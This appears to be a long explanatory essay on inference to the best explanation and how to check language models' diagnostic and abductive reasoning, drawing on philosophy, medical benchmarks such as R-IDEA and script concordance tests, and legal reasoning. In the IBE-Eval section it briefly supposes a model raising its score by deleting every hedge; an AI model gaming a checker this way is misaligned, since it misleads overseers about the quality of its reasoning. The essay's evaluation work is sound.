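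A hypothesis fits known mechanisms if the supposed cause would produce the findings through an established process. For example, bacteria can climb from the bladder to the kidney, but nobody knows of a way for a cold draught to inflame a kidney by itself. Astronomers relied on a similar criterion in the nineteenth century, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Newton's theory of gravitation had succeeded for so long that John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet rather than give up the theory, and observers soon found Neptune.

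Lipton distinguished the "loveliest" explanation, which would give the most understanding if true, from the "likeliest", which has the most support. A conspiracy theory can be lovely, because it traces many seemingly unrelated events to one source, and still be very unlikely. Language models write fluent explanations of nearly anything, so a checker that rewards loveliness will often reward the wrong hypothesis.

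### Walton's critical questions

The criteria concern the hypotheses, but a conclusion can also be premature because of how the search went. Douglas Walton, in *Abductive, Presumptive and Plausible Arguments* (2001), wrote the inference so that the search is part of it. His premises are that an explanation is satisfactory and that no alternative "given so far" is as satisfactory, and his conclusion is only that the explanation is plausible as a hypothesis. He attached four critical questions, which in slightly simpler words are:

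- How satisfactory is the explanation in itself, apart from its rivals?
- How much better is it than the rivals offered so far?
- How thorough has the search been?
- Would it be better to continue the inquiry than to conclude now?

Walton drew on the Josephsons, who also asked how reliable the data are and how serious the consequences of being wrong would be. The woman with the fever might have appendicitis, and an untreated appendix can burst, so the physician has reason to keep investigating even if a kidney infection seems a much better explanation.

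According to Walton, a critic can suspend this kind of argument just by asking a good critical question, whereas a critic of a statistical argument has to produce evidence that the sample was too small. An unanswered question about a step in a model's trace is therefore a reason to withhold acceptance of the step, but not to mark it as false. Walton recognised that a critic could keep asking questions forever, and his answer was to delay the final assessment until the dialogue closes. That doesn't help much with a finished trace, so whoever builds the checker has to decide beforehand which questions a trace must answer.

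### Putting numbers on the comparison

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns the comparison into arithmetic. It needs two numbers for each hypothesis H. The prior is how probable H was before the evidence E came in, and the likelihood is how probable E would be if H were true. When exactly one hypothesis on the list is true, the rule is:

P(H given E) = prior of H × likelihood of H ÷ the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses

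Only the relative sizes of the priors matter, so any weights in the same proportions give the same result. All the numbers in this table are invented. The last column adds appendicitis, a hypothesis the physician left out.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Likelihood | Product | Probability, first three only | Probability, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney infection | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 85.7% | 60.0% |
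| Kidney stone | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Bladder infection | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Appendicitis | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | not on the list | 30.0% |

With three hypotheses, the products add up to 2.1, so the probability of a kidney infection is 1.8 ÷ 2.1, or 86%. The bladder infection was the most probable at the start but is now the least probable, because it rarely produces all three findings. Adding appendicitis as a fourth hypothesis raises the total to 3.0 and lowers the probability of a kidney infection to 60%, even though the patient's findings are the same.

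Most of the criteria are already part of this calculation. A hypothesis with good coverage has a high likelihood, and one that contradicts the evidence has a likelihood of zero. Simplicity and fit with known mechanisms mainly affect the prior. A checker that computes a probability and then adds points for simplicity may therefore count simplicity twice.

### The best of a bad lot

The 86% was correct arithmetic on an incomplete list. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this weakness into a general objection in 1989: the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only "the best of a bad lot". He restated it as one of the four authors of Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*. In outline:

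1. People can choose only among the explanations they have come up with.
2. The best of these is likely to be true only if the truth is likely to be among them.
3. Comparing the explanations with one another does not show that the truth is among them.
4. So anyone who accepts the winner needs a further premise, that no explanation they have missed is as good.

A comparison can miss the right explanation because nobody has thought of it yet. In 1859 Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing an unseen planet, as he had done successfully for Uranus. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan, but it does not exist. Physicists now explain the oddity with general relativity, which nobody could have put on the list of rivals until Einstein published it in 1915.

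The philosopher Stathis Psillos objects that accepted theories rule out most hypotheses before scientists compare the rest. He also reads van Fraassen as claiming that the true hypothesis is probably not among those considered. Ladyman and colleagues reply that van Fraassen's argument requires only that it might not be, since anyone who accepts the best of those hypotheses must give a reason to think the true one is among them. They add that Psillos's defence is circular, because the main arguments for believing the accepted theories are themselves inferences to the best explanation.

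That reply is stronger against theories of unobservable particles than against medical diagnoses, because a surgeon can look at an appendix. The physician also made a more ordinary mistake than Le Verrier, since she left appendicitis off her list and it is in every textbook. A checker with a medical reference could catch that omission, but could not have caught Le Verrier's with any reference available in 1859.

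Another reply is to complete the list by adding "none of the above", so that one of the hypotheses must be true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "none of the above" makes no definite predictions. It therefore has no definite likelihood. If the physician gives it a weight of 1.5, the probability of a kidney infection could be anywhere from 86%, if the likelihood is 0, to 50%, if it is 1. Adding it is still useful as a warning, because the probability of a kidney infection falls below 80% once the likelihood passes 0.1.

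Musgrave and Lipton proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough in itself. This requirement rules out the worst cases, in which every hypothesis on the list is weak, but no one has supplied a general criterion for "good enough". The requirement also would not have prevented the physician's mistake, since a kidney infection explains her patient's findings very well.

Theo Kuipers's reply is the most useful for a checker. When one hypothesis explains the evidence better than the others on the list, he inferred only that it is closer to the truth than they are. Similarly, in the example, adding appendicitis to the list lowers the probability of a kidney infection from 86% to 60%, but the infection remains nine times as probable as a stone (1.8 against 0.2). So the comparison justifies "much more likely than a stone", but "86% likely" also depends on the list being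 complete. A trace that includes the 86% figure should give some reason to believe that the list is complete.

Van Fraassen thought a person could rationally believe something because it explains the evidence, but he objected to making this a rule that everyone must follow. His objection applies more strongly to an automated checker, which follows a rule, than to a physician who uses the comparison of rival hypotheses as one guide among several.

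### Does explanatory merit add to probability?

Even when the list of hypotheses is complete, the evidence may not favor a single one. Ladyman and colleagues mention Bohm's mechanics, which makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics. If two hypotheses give every possible finding the same likelihood, no evidence will change the ratio of their probabilities. Many philosophers nevertheless think one of them can be more credible because it explains better. Their usual example is Einstein's special relativity, which they prefer to Lorentz's theory because it makes the same predictions without an undetectable "ether" filling space.

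Van Fraassen argued that a rule giving extra probability for explanatory merit is redundant if it always agrees with Bayes' rule and harmful if it doesn't. Suppose the rule gives the best explanation a bonus, adding 0.4 to the kidney infection's product. The probability of kidney infection rises from 86% to 2.2 ÷ 2.5, or 88%. Before examining the patient, a physician who follows this rule would regard £86 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the patient has both the three findings and a kidney infection, with a refund if the patient lacks the findings. After seeing the findings, the physician would pay £88 for the same ticket. A bookmaker who knows the rule can buy the ticket from the physician at £86 and sell it back at £88 if the findings appear, making £2. By adding a small side bet on whether they will appear, the bookmaker can make sure the physician loses money either way.

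Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms answered that a loss of this kind might be worth accepting if the rule had other benefits. Igor Douven, who had defended van Fraassen in 1997, later found such a benefit in computer simulations, where rules with an explanatory bonus were on average quicker than Bayes' rule to give the true hypothesis a high probability. Floridi and colleagues also cite simulations by Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers in which inference to the best explanation did better than Bayesian inference among agents in social settings. In these simulations there is a trade-off between speed and avoiding losses, and a bonus also speeds up belief in a false hypothesis when the true one is missing from the list.

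Lipton thought the two approaches were compatible. Probability theory doesn't supply the priors, and often doesn't supply the likelihoods either, so he proposed that people use explanatory considerations to estimate them. How much this advice changes is hard to tell, because someone who ignores explanation might happen to choose the same priors or even more favourable ones. When hospitals have good figures on how common a disease is and how often it causes each symptom, explanatory merit seems to add little. Without such figures, judging how well a hypothesis explains the findings may be the only way to estimate these probabilities.

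Adding detail to a hypothesis does not make it more probable. "A kidney infection that spread from the bladder after a long flight" explains more than "a kidney infection", but it can't be more probable, since every case of the first is also a case of the second. Most rival hypotheses are not more detailed versions of each other, so van Fraassen went too far when he used this point against inference to the best explanation in general. The point does apply when a language model pads its diagnosis with a convincing story.

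### How new information defeats a conclusion

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a defeasible inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. The scan of the inflamed appendix rebuts the diagnosis of kidney infection, because it supports a rival. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true. Pollock's standard example is an object that looks red. Learning that a red light is shining on it removes the reason to think it is red, but gives no reason to think it is another colour, because red objects also look red in that light.

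Suppose the laboratory finds no bacteria in the woman's urine, which counts against a kidney infection, and then reports that it confused her sample with another patient's. The mix-up undercuts the inference from the test. Another patient's result is equally probable whichever disease the woman has, so the physician should return to the estimate made before the test. A model that then assigned infection a higher probability than it had before the test would be treating the mix-up as a positive result. After the scan, by contrast, a good trace should move to a new conclusion.

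Harman (1973) made a related condition part of the conclusion. The reasoner infers both the explanation and that no evidence undermines it. On that account, a physician who knows of an unread scan result has to consider what it might show before accepting her diagnosis. A step-level checker can apply the same condition by looking for test results that the case mentions but the trace does not address.

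### Scoring explanations automatically

An early attempt to automate the comparison was IBE-Eval, which Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) describe in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. They gave models everyday questions with two possible answers, such as whether a balloon expanded because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it. The model had to write an if-then explanation for *each* answer, and IBE-Eval scored the two explanations on four features:

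- Consistency, which here means that a logic program could prove the outcome from the proposed cause and the model's if-then rules.
- Parsimony, from the number of rules in the proof and the number of new nouns in the explanation.
- Coherence, from a language model's estimate of how strongly each "if" supports its "then".
- Uncertainty, from the amount of hedging, such as "might" and "probably".

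A simple regression, fitted to a small set of examples, combined the scores and chose the explanation with the higher total.

Choosing by consistency alone gave the right answer 51% to 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models could build a proof for nearly anything. One proof was that pricking the balloon lowers the pressure inside it, so the outside air makes it expand. The logic program accepted this proof, though its coherence score was lower than that of the sensible explanation (0.28 against 0.51). This is the weakness of validity tests described in the previous section, and here the model could supply any premises.

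All the features together gave an accuracy of 70% to 77% across models and question sets. People given the same kind of explanations chose correctly at least 90% of the time. The models were GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA 2, so the scores are of historical interest, but two limits of the design still matter. Dalal and colleagues did not check whether the explanations were factually true, and both candidates were supplied in advance, so the test could not detect a bad lot.

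Hedging was the strongest predictor in their analysis, because the models hedged more when defending the wrong answer. It was a good clue in 2024, but it would be a bad standard. A diagnosis would lose points for careful wording such as Peirce's "reason to suspect", and a model trained to raise its score could do so by deleting every "probably".

### What current models do with rival hypotheses

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the survey of abduction, combines 27 existing datasets, ranging from everyday stories to medical cases and computer failures. It tests eight newer models on them, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash.

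The models were much better at choosing an explanation than at writing one. On short stories with a gap in the middle, they averaged 84.5% when they picked from supplied explanations and 38.2% when they had to write their own. Another language model judged whether the written answers matched a reference explanation, so some reasonable alternatives may have been marked wrong. Even so, a difference this large suggests that tests with supplied options hide much of the bad-lot problem.

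For three of the models, Salimi and colleagues also compared the traces behind right and wrong answers. Traces that led to right answers used more of the available observations (72% against 61%) and compared more of the possible pairs of hypotheses (a score of 0.62 against 0.52). Whether the reasoning ran from evidence to hypothesis or began with a guess made almost no difference. These results modestly support checking how fully a trace uses the observations and compares hypotheses, but they give little reason to require a particular order.

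A trace can compare rival hypotheses and still reject the right one, as happened with a mystery story about who took a signed book. GPT-5.6-Luna chose Rusty because a note was tucked into chapter 16 and Rusty knew that chapter was significant. It considered Uncle Ezra but rejected him because his decoy scheme did not explain how the real book disappeared. However, only Ezra controlled the real book's hiding place, and another trace used that fact to reach the right answer. A checker could find the mistake by asking which facts the rejected hypothesis would explain.

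Longer traces went with lower accuracy. On short questions, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when its trace had two steps and 53.1% when it had eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. Very short traces were not always best. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy rose from 18.4% at one step to 78.6% at six. These figures are a reason not to treat length as a sign of care, but they don't show that shortening a trace would improve accuracy, because hard questions probably produce both long traces and wrong answers.

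The remaining evaluations supplied the evidence gradually. In some, mostly medical, the model could ask questions or order tests. Only 35% of these episodes began with a relevant action. Those episodes ended correctly 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. The first action may not have caused the difference, since a model that understands the case will both ask better questions and answer better. The share of relevant actions also fell as the episodes went on, so more questions did not necessarily bring in more useful evidence, which bears on Walton's question about continuing the inquiry.

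In one task, the models had no control over the evidence. They had to name the group behind a cyberattack and could change their answer after each of four to six batches of clues. In 314 of the 400 episodes (78.5%), the model named the same group every time. Keeping an answer is reasonable if it is right, but only 79 episodes ended with the right answer, and seven of those had started with a wrong one. The model therefore repeated a wrong name throughout at least 242 of the 314 episodes. In two other episodes, it went from a right first answer to a wrong final one.

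Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on their first explanation. They may well be right, but the models may also have known too little about the right group to think of it, in which case further clues could not have helped them select it. The researchers also switched off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning and ran each episode only once. Frequent revision did not by itself produce better answers, since the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never named the right group.

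## How physicians reach and check a diagnosis

Physicians usually have to start comparing hypotheses before they have gathered most of the evidence. A patient arrives with two or three complaints, and the physician chooses her questions and tests based on what she suspects. Medical schools have taught and assessed this reasoning for decades, so medicine has tools for grading it. Researchers have recently applied these tools to language models.

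### The diagnostic cycle

Sooknanan, Seemungal and colleagues (2019), in *Not so elementary*, describe diagnosis as a cycle that uses Peirce's three kinds of inference in turn:

1. Abduction: from a few early findings, the physician thinks of several diseases that would explain them.
2. Deduction: for each disease, she works out what else she should find if the patient has it.
3. Induction: she examines and tests the patient, compares the results with the predictions, and becomes more or less confident in each disease.

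If the results leave something unexplained, she returns to the first step. "Induction" here means testing a hypothesis by its predictions, which is broader than generalising from a handful of beans. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* (Pierotti and Cremaschi, 2026) gives the same sequence and adds that physicians judge each hypothesis by how coherently it explains a changing clinical picture.

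Sooknanan and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a 42-year-old man who had pain in his upper abdomen and sudden shortness of breath. His doctors considered four causes: pancreatitis, pneumonia, a heart attack and a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the lung. Pancreatitis should raise certain enzymes in the blood, but his were not raised. A blood test and a heart tracing counted against a heart attack. A chest scan then showed a clot, along with hazy patches that a clot does not usually cause. Although the man was improving, his doctors kept looking and found sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs and other organs. They concluded that it had caused the clot.

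The deductive standard fits only part of diagnosis. The argument "If he had pancreatitis, his enzymes would be raised; they are not; so he does not have pancreatitis" is valid, but some patients with pancreatitis have normal enzymes, so a normal result makes the disease unlikely but does not rule it out.

Physicians must also choose which hypothesis to test first, and the most probable one is not always the right choice. Pietarinen and Stanley (2025), in *The logic of medical reasoning*, apply Peirce's principle of economy, which is to consider the money, time and effort each test would take. They also rank hypotheses by urgency. In one of their cases, a 54-year-old man developed severe chest pain. The emergency team first considered a heart attack and related conditions, then heard a heart murmur and ordered urgent imaging, which led to a diagnosis of a tear in the wall of the aorta. A checker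 should therefore not mark down a trace just because tests for an improbable but dangerous disease come before tests for a likely and harmless one.

### What physicians do in practice

The best-known study of working physicians is *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka. They watched experienced physicians interview actors who played patients, and had the physicians explain their thinking. The physicians formed hypotheses within minutes, before they had all the facts. They kept only a handful of hypotheses in mind at a time and used them to decide what to ask next.

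Elstein and his colleagues also compared physicians whose peers considered them excellent diagnosticians with other physicians, and found no clear difference in method. A physician who did well on one case might do badly on the next. The most likely explanation is that success depends more on knowledge of the particular disease than on general reasoning skill. Sooknanan and colleagues make a similar point about chest pain, which has over 100 causes. A physician who has never learned about collapsed lungs cannot suspect one, however carefully she reasons. So a checker that examines only the form of the reasoning, without medical knowledge, will miss much of what separates good diagnoses from bad ones.

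Physicians' lists of possible diagnoses are short partly because of memory. According to Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, people can hold only about four or five items in working memory, which limits how many diagnoses a physician can weigh at once. Language models can easily list thirty, which matters when researchers score models and physicians by the same rules.

Greengrass also describes a faster route, in which a physician recognises a familiar disease from experience without consciously working through alternatives. The physician may write down reasons only afterwards, so a medical note, like a model's trace, can be unfaithful to the reasoning that produced the conclusion. Medical graders generally accept this and judge the written reasons on their merits.

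### Verifying a working diagnosis

When one hypothesis has pulled ahead, the physician treats it as a working diagnosis and checks it with three questions:

- Does it account for all the findings, including normal results?
- Is it physiologically coherent, so that the disease could produce these findings in this patient?
- Is it the simplest account that is adequate?

These are the criteria of coverage, fit with known mechanisms and simplicity, applied to a diagnosis already chosen over the listed alternatives. For the man with the clot, "pulmonary embolism" was simple and explained his breathlessness, but it did not explain the hazy patches. It was also unclear why he had a clot, since his only known risk factor was obesity. Adding sarcoidosis explains the patches and may explain the clot, though the link to the clot is weaker because his doctors found only six published cases of sarcoidosis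 causing an embolism. Sarcoidosis and an unrelated clot would also account for the same findings.

Coverage includes expected findings that are absent. Sooknanan and colleagues compare this with the Sherlock Holmes story in which a watchdog's failure to bark shows that it knew the intruder. When the laboratory finds no bacteria in the urine of the woman with the fever, a diagnosis of kidney infection has to account for their absence.

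Premature closure is the mistake of settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon analysed 100 diagnostic errors for *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005) and found that premature closure was the most common single cause. The mistake is clearly common, although the researchers knew how each case had turned out, which can make an overlooked alternative seem more obvious than it was.

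Verification does not reliably prevent a physician from settling on a diagnosis too early. When the woman with the fever arrived, a diagnosis of kidney infection would have passed all three questions. These questions compare a diagnosis with the findings collected so far, and a physician who settles too early stops looking for more. The physician also needs to ask what else could produce these findings and which test would distinguish the possibilities.

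A physician can also gather too much data, and Pietarinen and Stanley describe a balance between doing so and premature closure. Each extra test takes time and money, may harm the patient, and may turn up an abnormality unrelated to the illness.

### Scoring a written justification

The Revised-IDEA scale, or R-IDEA, measures how well a physician has justified a diagnosis in writing. Verity Schaye and colleagues published it in 2022 for grading trainee doctors' admission notes. Raters give each note one score out of 10, based on four things: a summary that interprets the case, a prioritised list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and an explanation of the alternatives.

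For the woman with the fever, a note that said only "kidney infection, start antibiotics" would score poorly even if the diagnosis were correct. A better note would connect her flank pain and fever to the kidney, and explain why a stone or appendicitis was less likely but still possible. The reasons have to support that ranking without necessarily entailing the diagnosis.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used R-IDEA to grade o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The model worked through 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, as more information became available. Two physicians graded the 80 responses and agreed on 79 of them.

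| Who wrote the justification | Perfect scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Attending (senior) physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Residents (doctors in specialist training) | 16 of 72 | 22% |

The close agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade support, though agreement is easier when nearly all the responses are perfect. It is harder to conclude that o1-preview reasons better than senior physicians, because the physicians' scores came from an earlier study and physicians are used to writing brief notes for colleagues who can fill in the gaps.

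In the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues also measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a physician must consider, included in responses to the first stage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. The model therefore wrote much better justifications but was not clearly better at listing dangerous diagnoses, which helps protect patients from premature closure. R-IDEA is also of little further use for comparing models, because a 2024 model already gets nearly full marks.

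### Scoring a change of belief

The script concordance test measures the narrower skill of judging how a new finding should change belief in a hypothesis. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new finding. The candidate answers on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and examiners compare the answer with those of a panel of experienced physicians.

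Suppose the case is the woman with the fever, the hypothesis is a kidney infection, and the new finding is pain when the physician taps her back over the kidney. Ten experts answer the question first. The examiners calculate the credit for each answer by dividing the number of experts who chose it by the number who chose the most popular answer.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
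| −2, much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| −1, less likely | 0 | 0 |
| 0, no change | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| +1, more likely | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| +2, much more likely | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |

In terms of Bayes' rule, the question is about the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is under one hypothesis than under another. The candidate does not have to say how probable the infection is. An answer of 0 corresponds to a ratio of 1, meaning the finding is equally probable under both hypotheses.

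Even experts do not score 100% on this test. Someone who answered as the panel did, choosing +1 six times in ten, +2 three times and 0 once, would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 77%. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports results for 155 people. The specialists averaged 76.7%, the residents 71.2% and the medical students 51.6%.

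For *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), Liam McCoy and colleagues collected 750 of these questions from ten sets used in several countries. They compared models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians who had taken the same tests. Of the first four models, GPT-4o did best with 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The later version in the journal NEJM AI covered ten models, and OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* Models matched or beat the students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

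The models chose −2 and +2 too often, and often failed to recognise that a new finding should change nothing. This is a serious fault in a diagnostic trace, because a model that treats every detail as strong evidence quickly becomes confident. Some of the lost marks may reflect a habit of choosing extreme answers more than poor medical judgement, since a candidate who recognises the right direction but exaggerates loses half the credit in the example above.

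PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible under uncertainty. The scores do not support this well. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) scored lower than GPT-4o, but o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. Some evidence suggests that a gap remained in newer models, though it comes from a different kind of exam. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on matching questions about prenatal diagnosis. On questions built around a patient's case, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than a chief physician.

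### When the experts are wrong

One objection to the script concordance test is that experts can agree and be wrong. In the test's guidelines, *Script Concordance Tests*, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) write that strong agreement with the panel is only "inferred" to mean the best use of the information.

A survey of 553 practitioners, mostly physicians, shows how large the problem could be. They estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result, and researchers compared their answers with ranges that an expert panel had derived from published studies. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same cases, and an earlier version of their paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), gives the figures. These are the median estimates for cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart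 muscle:

| | Before the test | After a positive result | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | 1–4.4% | 2–11% | About 2 to 3 times |
| Practitioners | 10% | 70% | About 21 times |
| o1-preview | 5% | 10.9% | About 2.3 times |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The practitioners' odds, for example, rose from 10:90 to 70:30, a factor of 21. Group medians give only a rough idea of how far each person's estimate moved. If practitioners like these sat on a concordance panel, most would presumably choose +2, and a model that chose +1 would lose marks even though its answer was more accurate.

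Models can also make the same mistakes as experts. In a case about urinary infection, practitioners' median estimate of the probability of infection after a positive test was 80%, and the median for both o1-preview and GPT-4 was 90%. Published evidence put it at 8.3% at most. Much of the error was in the starting estimates, which a concordance question does not cover, but the case shows that close agreement between models and physicians does not establish that either is right.

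Defenders of the test can reply that scores rise with experience, as they did in radiation oncology. If the panels' answers were arbitrary, years of training would not bring people closer to them. Panels also consist of experienced physicians in the relevant field, who may judge a test result better than the practitioners in the survey. And nobody has published a reliable figure for many of the questions, such as how much pain over the kidney should count in a woman with these symptoms.

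This is a good reason to think the scores measure something physicians learn, but some of what physicians learn may be false. Specialists who learned the same mistake in training would agree with a panel that learned it too. It makes sense to use published likelihood ratios where they exist and expert panels where they do not. A checker that relies on a panel should also report how divided the panel was, because a six-to-four split is much weaker grounds for rejecting a step than a unanimous answer.

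### Listing the possible diagnoses

Brodeur and colleagues also tested models on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two physicians established each patient's eventual diagnosis by reading the whole medical record, including follow-up visits. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and two other attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. The first two physicians graded the lists against the eventual diagnosis without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess who had. The table shows how often a list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

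| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is better evidence than the R-IDEA comparison, because the model and the physicians saw the same patients' records and the same people graded their answers. The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage but by only two at admission. The later records also included the treating doctors' assessments, so the model and the physicians were by then partly reading someone else's diagnosis.

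In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, AI professor Gustavo Carneiro points out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Neither the model nor the two physicians could question the patient or choose a test, so the experiment covers only part of the diagnostic cycle.

On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. If abduction means proposing a hypothesis that would explain the evidence, these results and the results above count against Pietarinen and Stanley's claim that machines do not make genuine abductions. They may have in mind a free play of ideas that comes before a hypothesis, but a checker cannot observe that in a physician's note either.

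Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested 21 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions followed the order of a consultation: listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, making a final diagnosis and deciding on treatment. Models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on listing possible diagnoses, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Failure rates for the final diagnosis stayed below 40%, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD.

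Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early (premature closure), whereas physicians keep several possibilities open. The models' overconfidence on the concordance questions makes this plausible, but the failure rate is poor evidence for it because a model failed a question unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A list that was too long therefore failed just like one that was too short. No physicians answered the questions for comparison, and the researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

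### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers awarded credit. Suppose a model lists kidney infection, kidney stone, bladder infection and appendicitis for the woman with the fever. Brodeur and colleagues would give this list full marks because it includes appendicitis. If the answer key had only kidney infection, kidney stone and appendicitis, Rao and colleagues would count the same list as a failure because it also includes bladder infection.

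An all-or-nothing rule produces high failure rates even when most individual judgements are right. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶), a failure rate of 82%. This example is hypothetical, but Peter Attia MD puts the models' accuracy on lists of diagnoses at about 75% when partial credit is allowed, which is compatible with a high failure rate under the all-or-nothing rule. A final diagnosis usually involves fewer separate judgements, so the rule raises its failure rate less.

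The scoring rules that Brodeur and colleagues used have the opposite weakness. Several of them reward long answers and seldom penalise wrong additions, as allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and graders still rated the plan "helpful". In another experiment, on how to manage five cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources, but the scoring was largely a checklist on which extra items could raise the score but not lower it. The emergency experiment is less open to this criticism because answers were limited to five diagnoses.

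The studies also seem to disagree about how well models perform when information is scarce, but their findings can both be true. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's announcement of the study by Rao and colleagues, emphasises that models do badly in this situation, while Brodeur and colleagues found that their model had its largest lead over physicians there. In the emergency cases, o1 also performed worst at triage, but the physicians did even worse than o1.

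The concordance test doesn't involve a list of diagnoses that a model could lengthen, which may be why o1-preview could get nearly perfect R-IDEA scores but only 58% on McCoy's questions. A model can write a thorough justification that covers every alternative and still misjudge how much one new result should change the ranking. A checker needs to test these abilities separately. For lists of diagnoses, it should also consider the harm each mistake could do, since leaving out appendicitis is far more dangerous than unnecessarily including a bladder infection.

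## How courts judge inferences from evidence

Courts set their standards of proof partly by the harm a mistake would do. A jury needs stronger evidence to convict someone of murder than to make them pay damages for the same death. So one jury could acquit O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995 and another could later hold him liable for the killing without contradicting the first.

A court has to find out what happened and then apply the law to it. These two tasks need different checks.

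### Applying a rule to settled facts

Suppose a town fines anyone who drives a vehicle in its park, and everyone agrees that Dana drove her truck there on Sunday. The argument for fining her looks deductive:

> Anyone who drives a vehicle in the park must pay a fine.
> Dana drove her truck in the park.
> A truck is a vehicle.
> Therefore Dana must pay a fine.

A solver could confirm that the argument is valid. The difficulty is in the words of the rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to show that general terms have clear cases and doubtful ones. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule doesn't settle whether an electric scooter is. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. To decide about the scooter, a judge must consider the ban's purpose, which a solver cannot do for her.

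Rules also have exceptions that nobody wrote down. If Dana drove in to reach a child who had stopped breathing, most judges would look for a reason not to fine her. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance, so applying a rule is defeasible in practice, even if a deductivist can reply that the law always contained an unstated exception for murderers. A strict check is useful once somebody has decided what the terms mean and which exceptions apply. This is roughly the situation in SARA's invented tax cases.

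### Comparing the parties' accounts

More often the parties disagree about the facts. Suppose Dana denies driving in the park. The town has tyre tracks that match her truck and a jogger who saw a short-haired woman at the wheel. Dana has short hair, but she says that her long-haired sister had borrowed the truck. The evidence doesn't entail either story.

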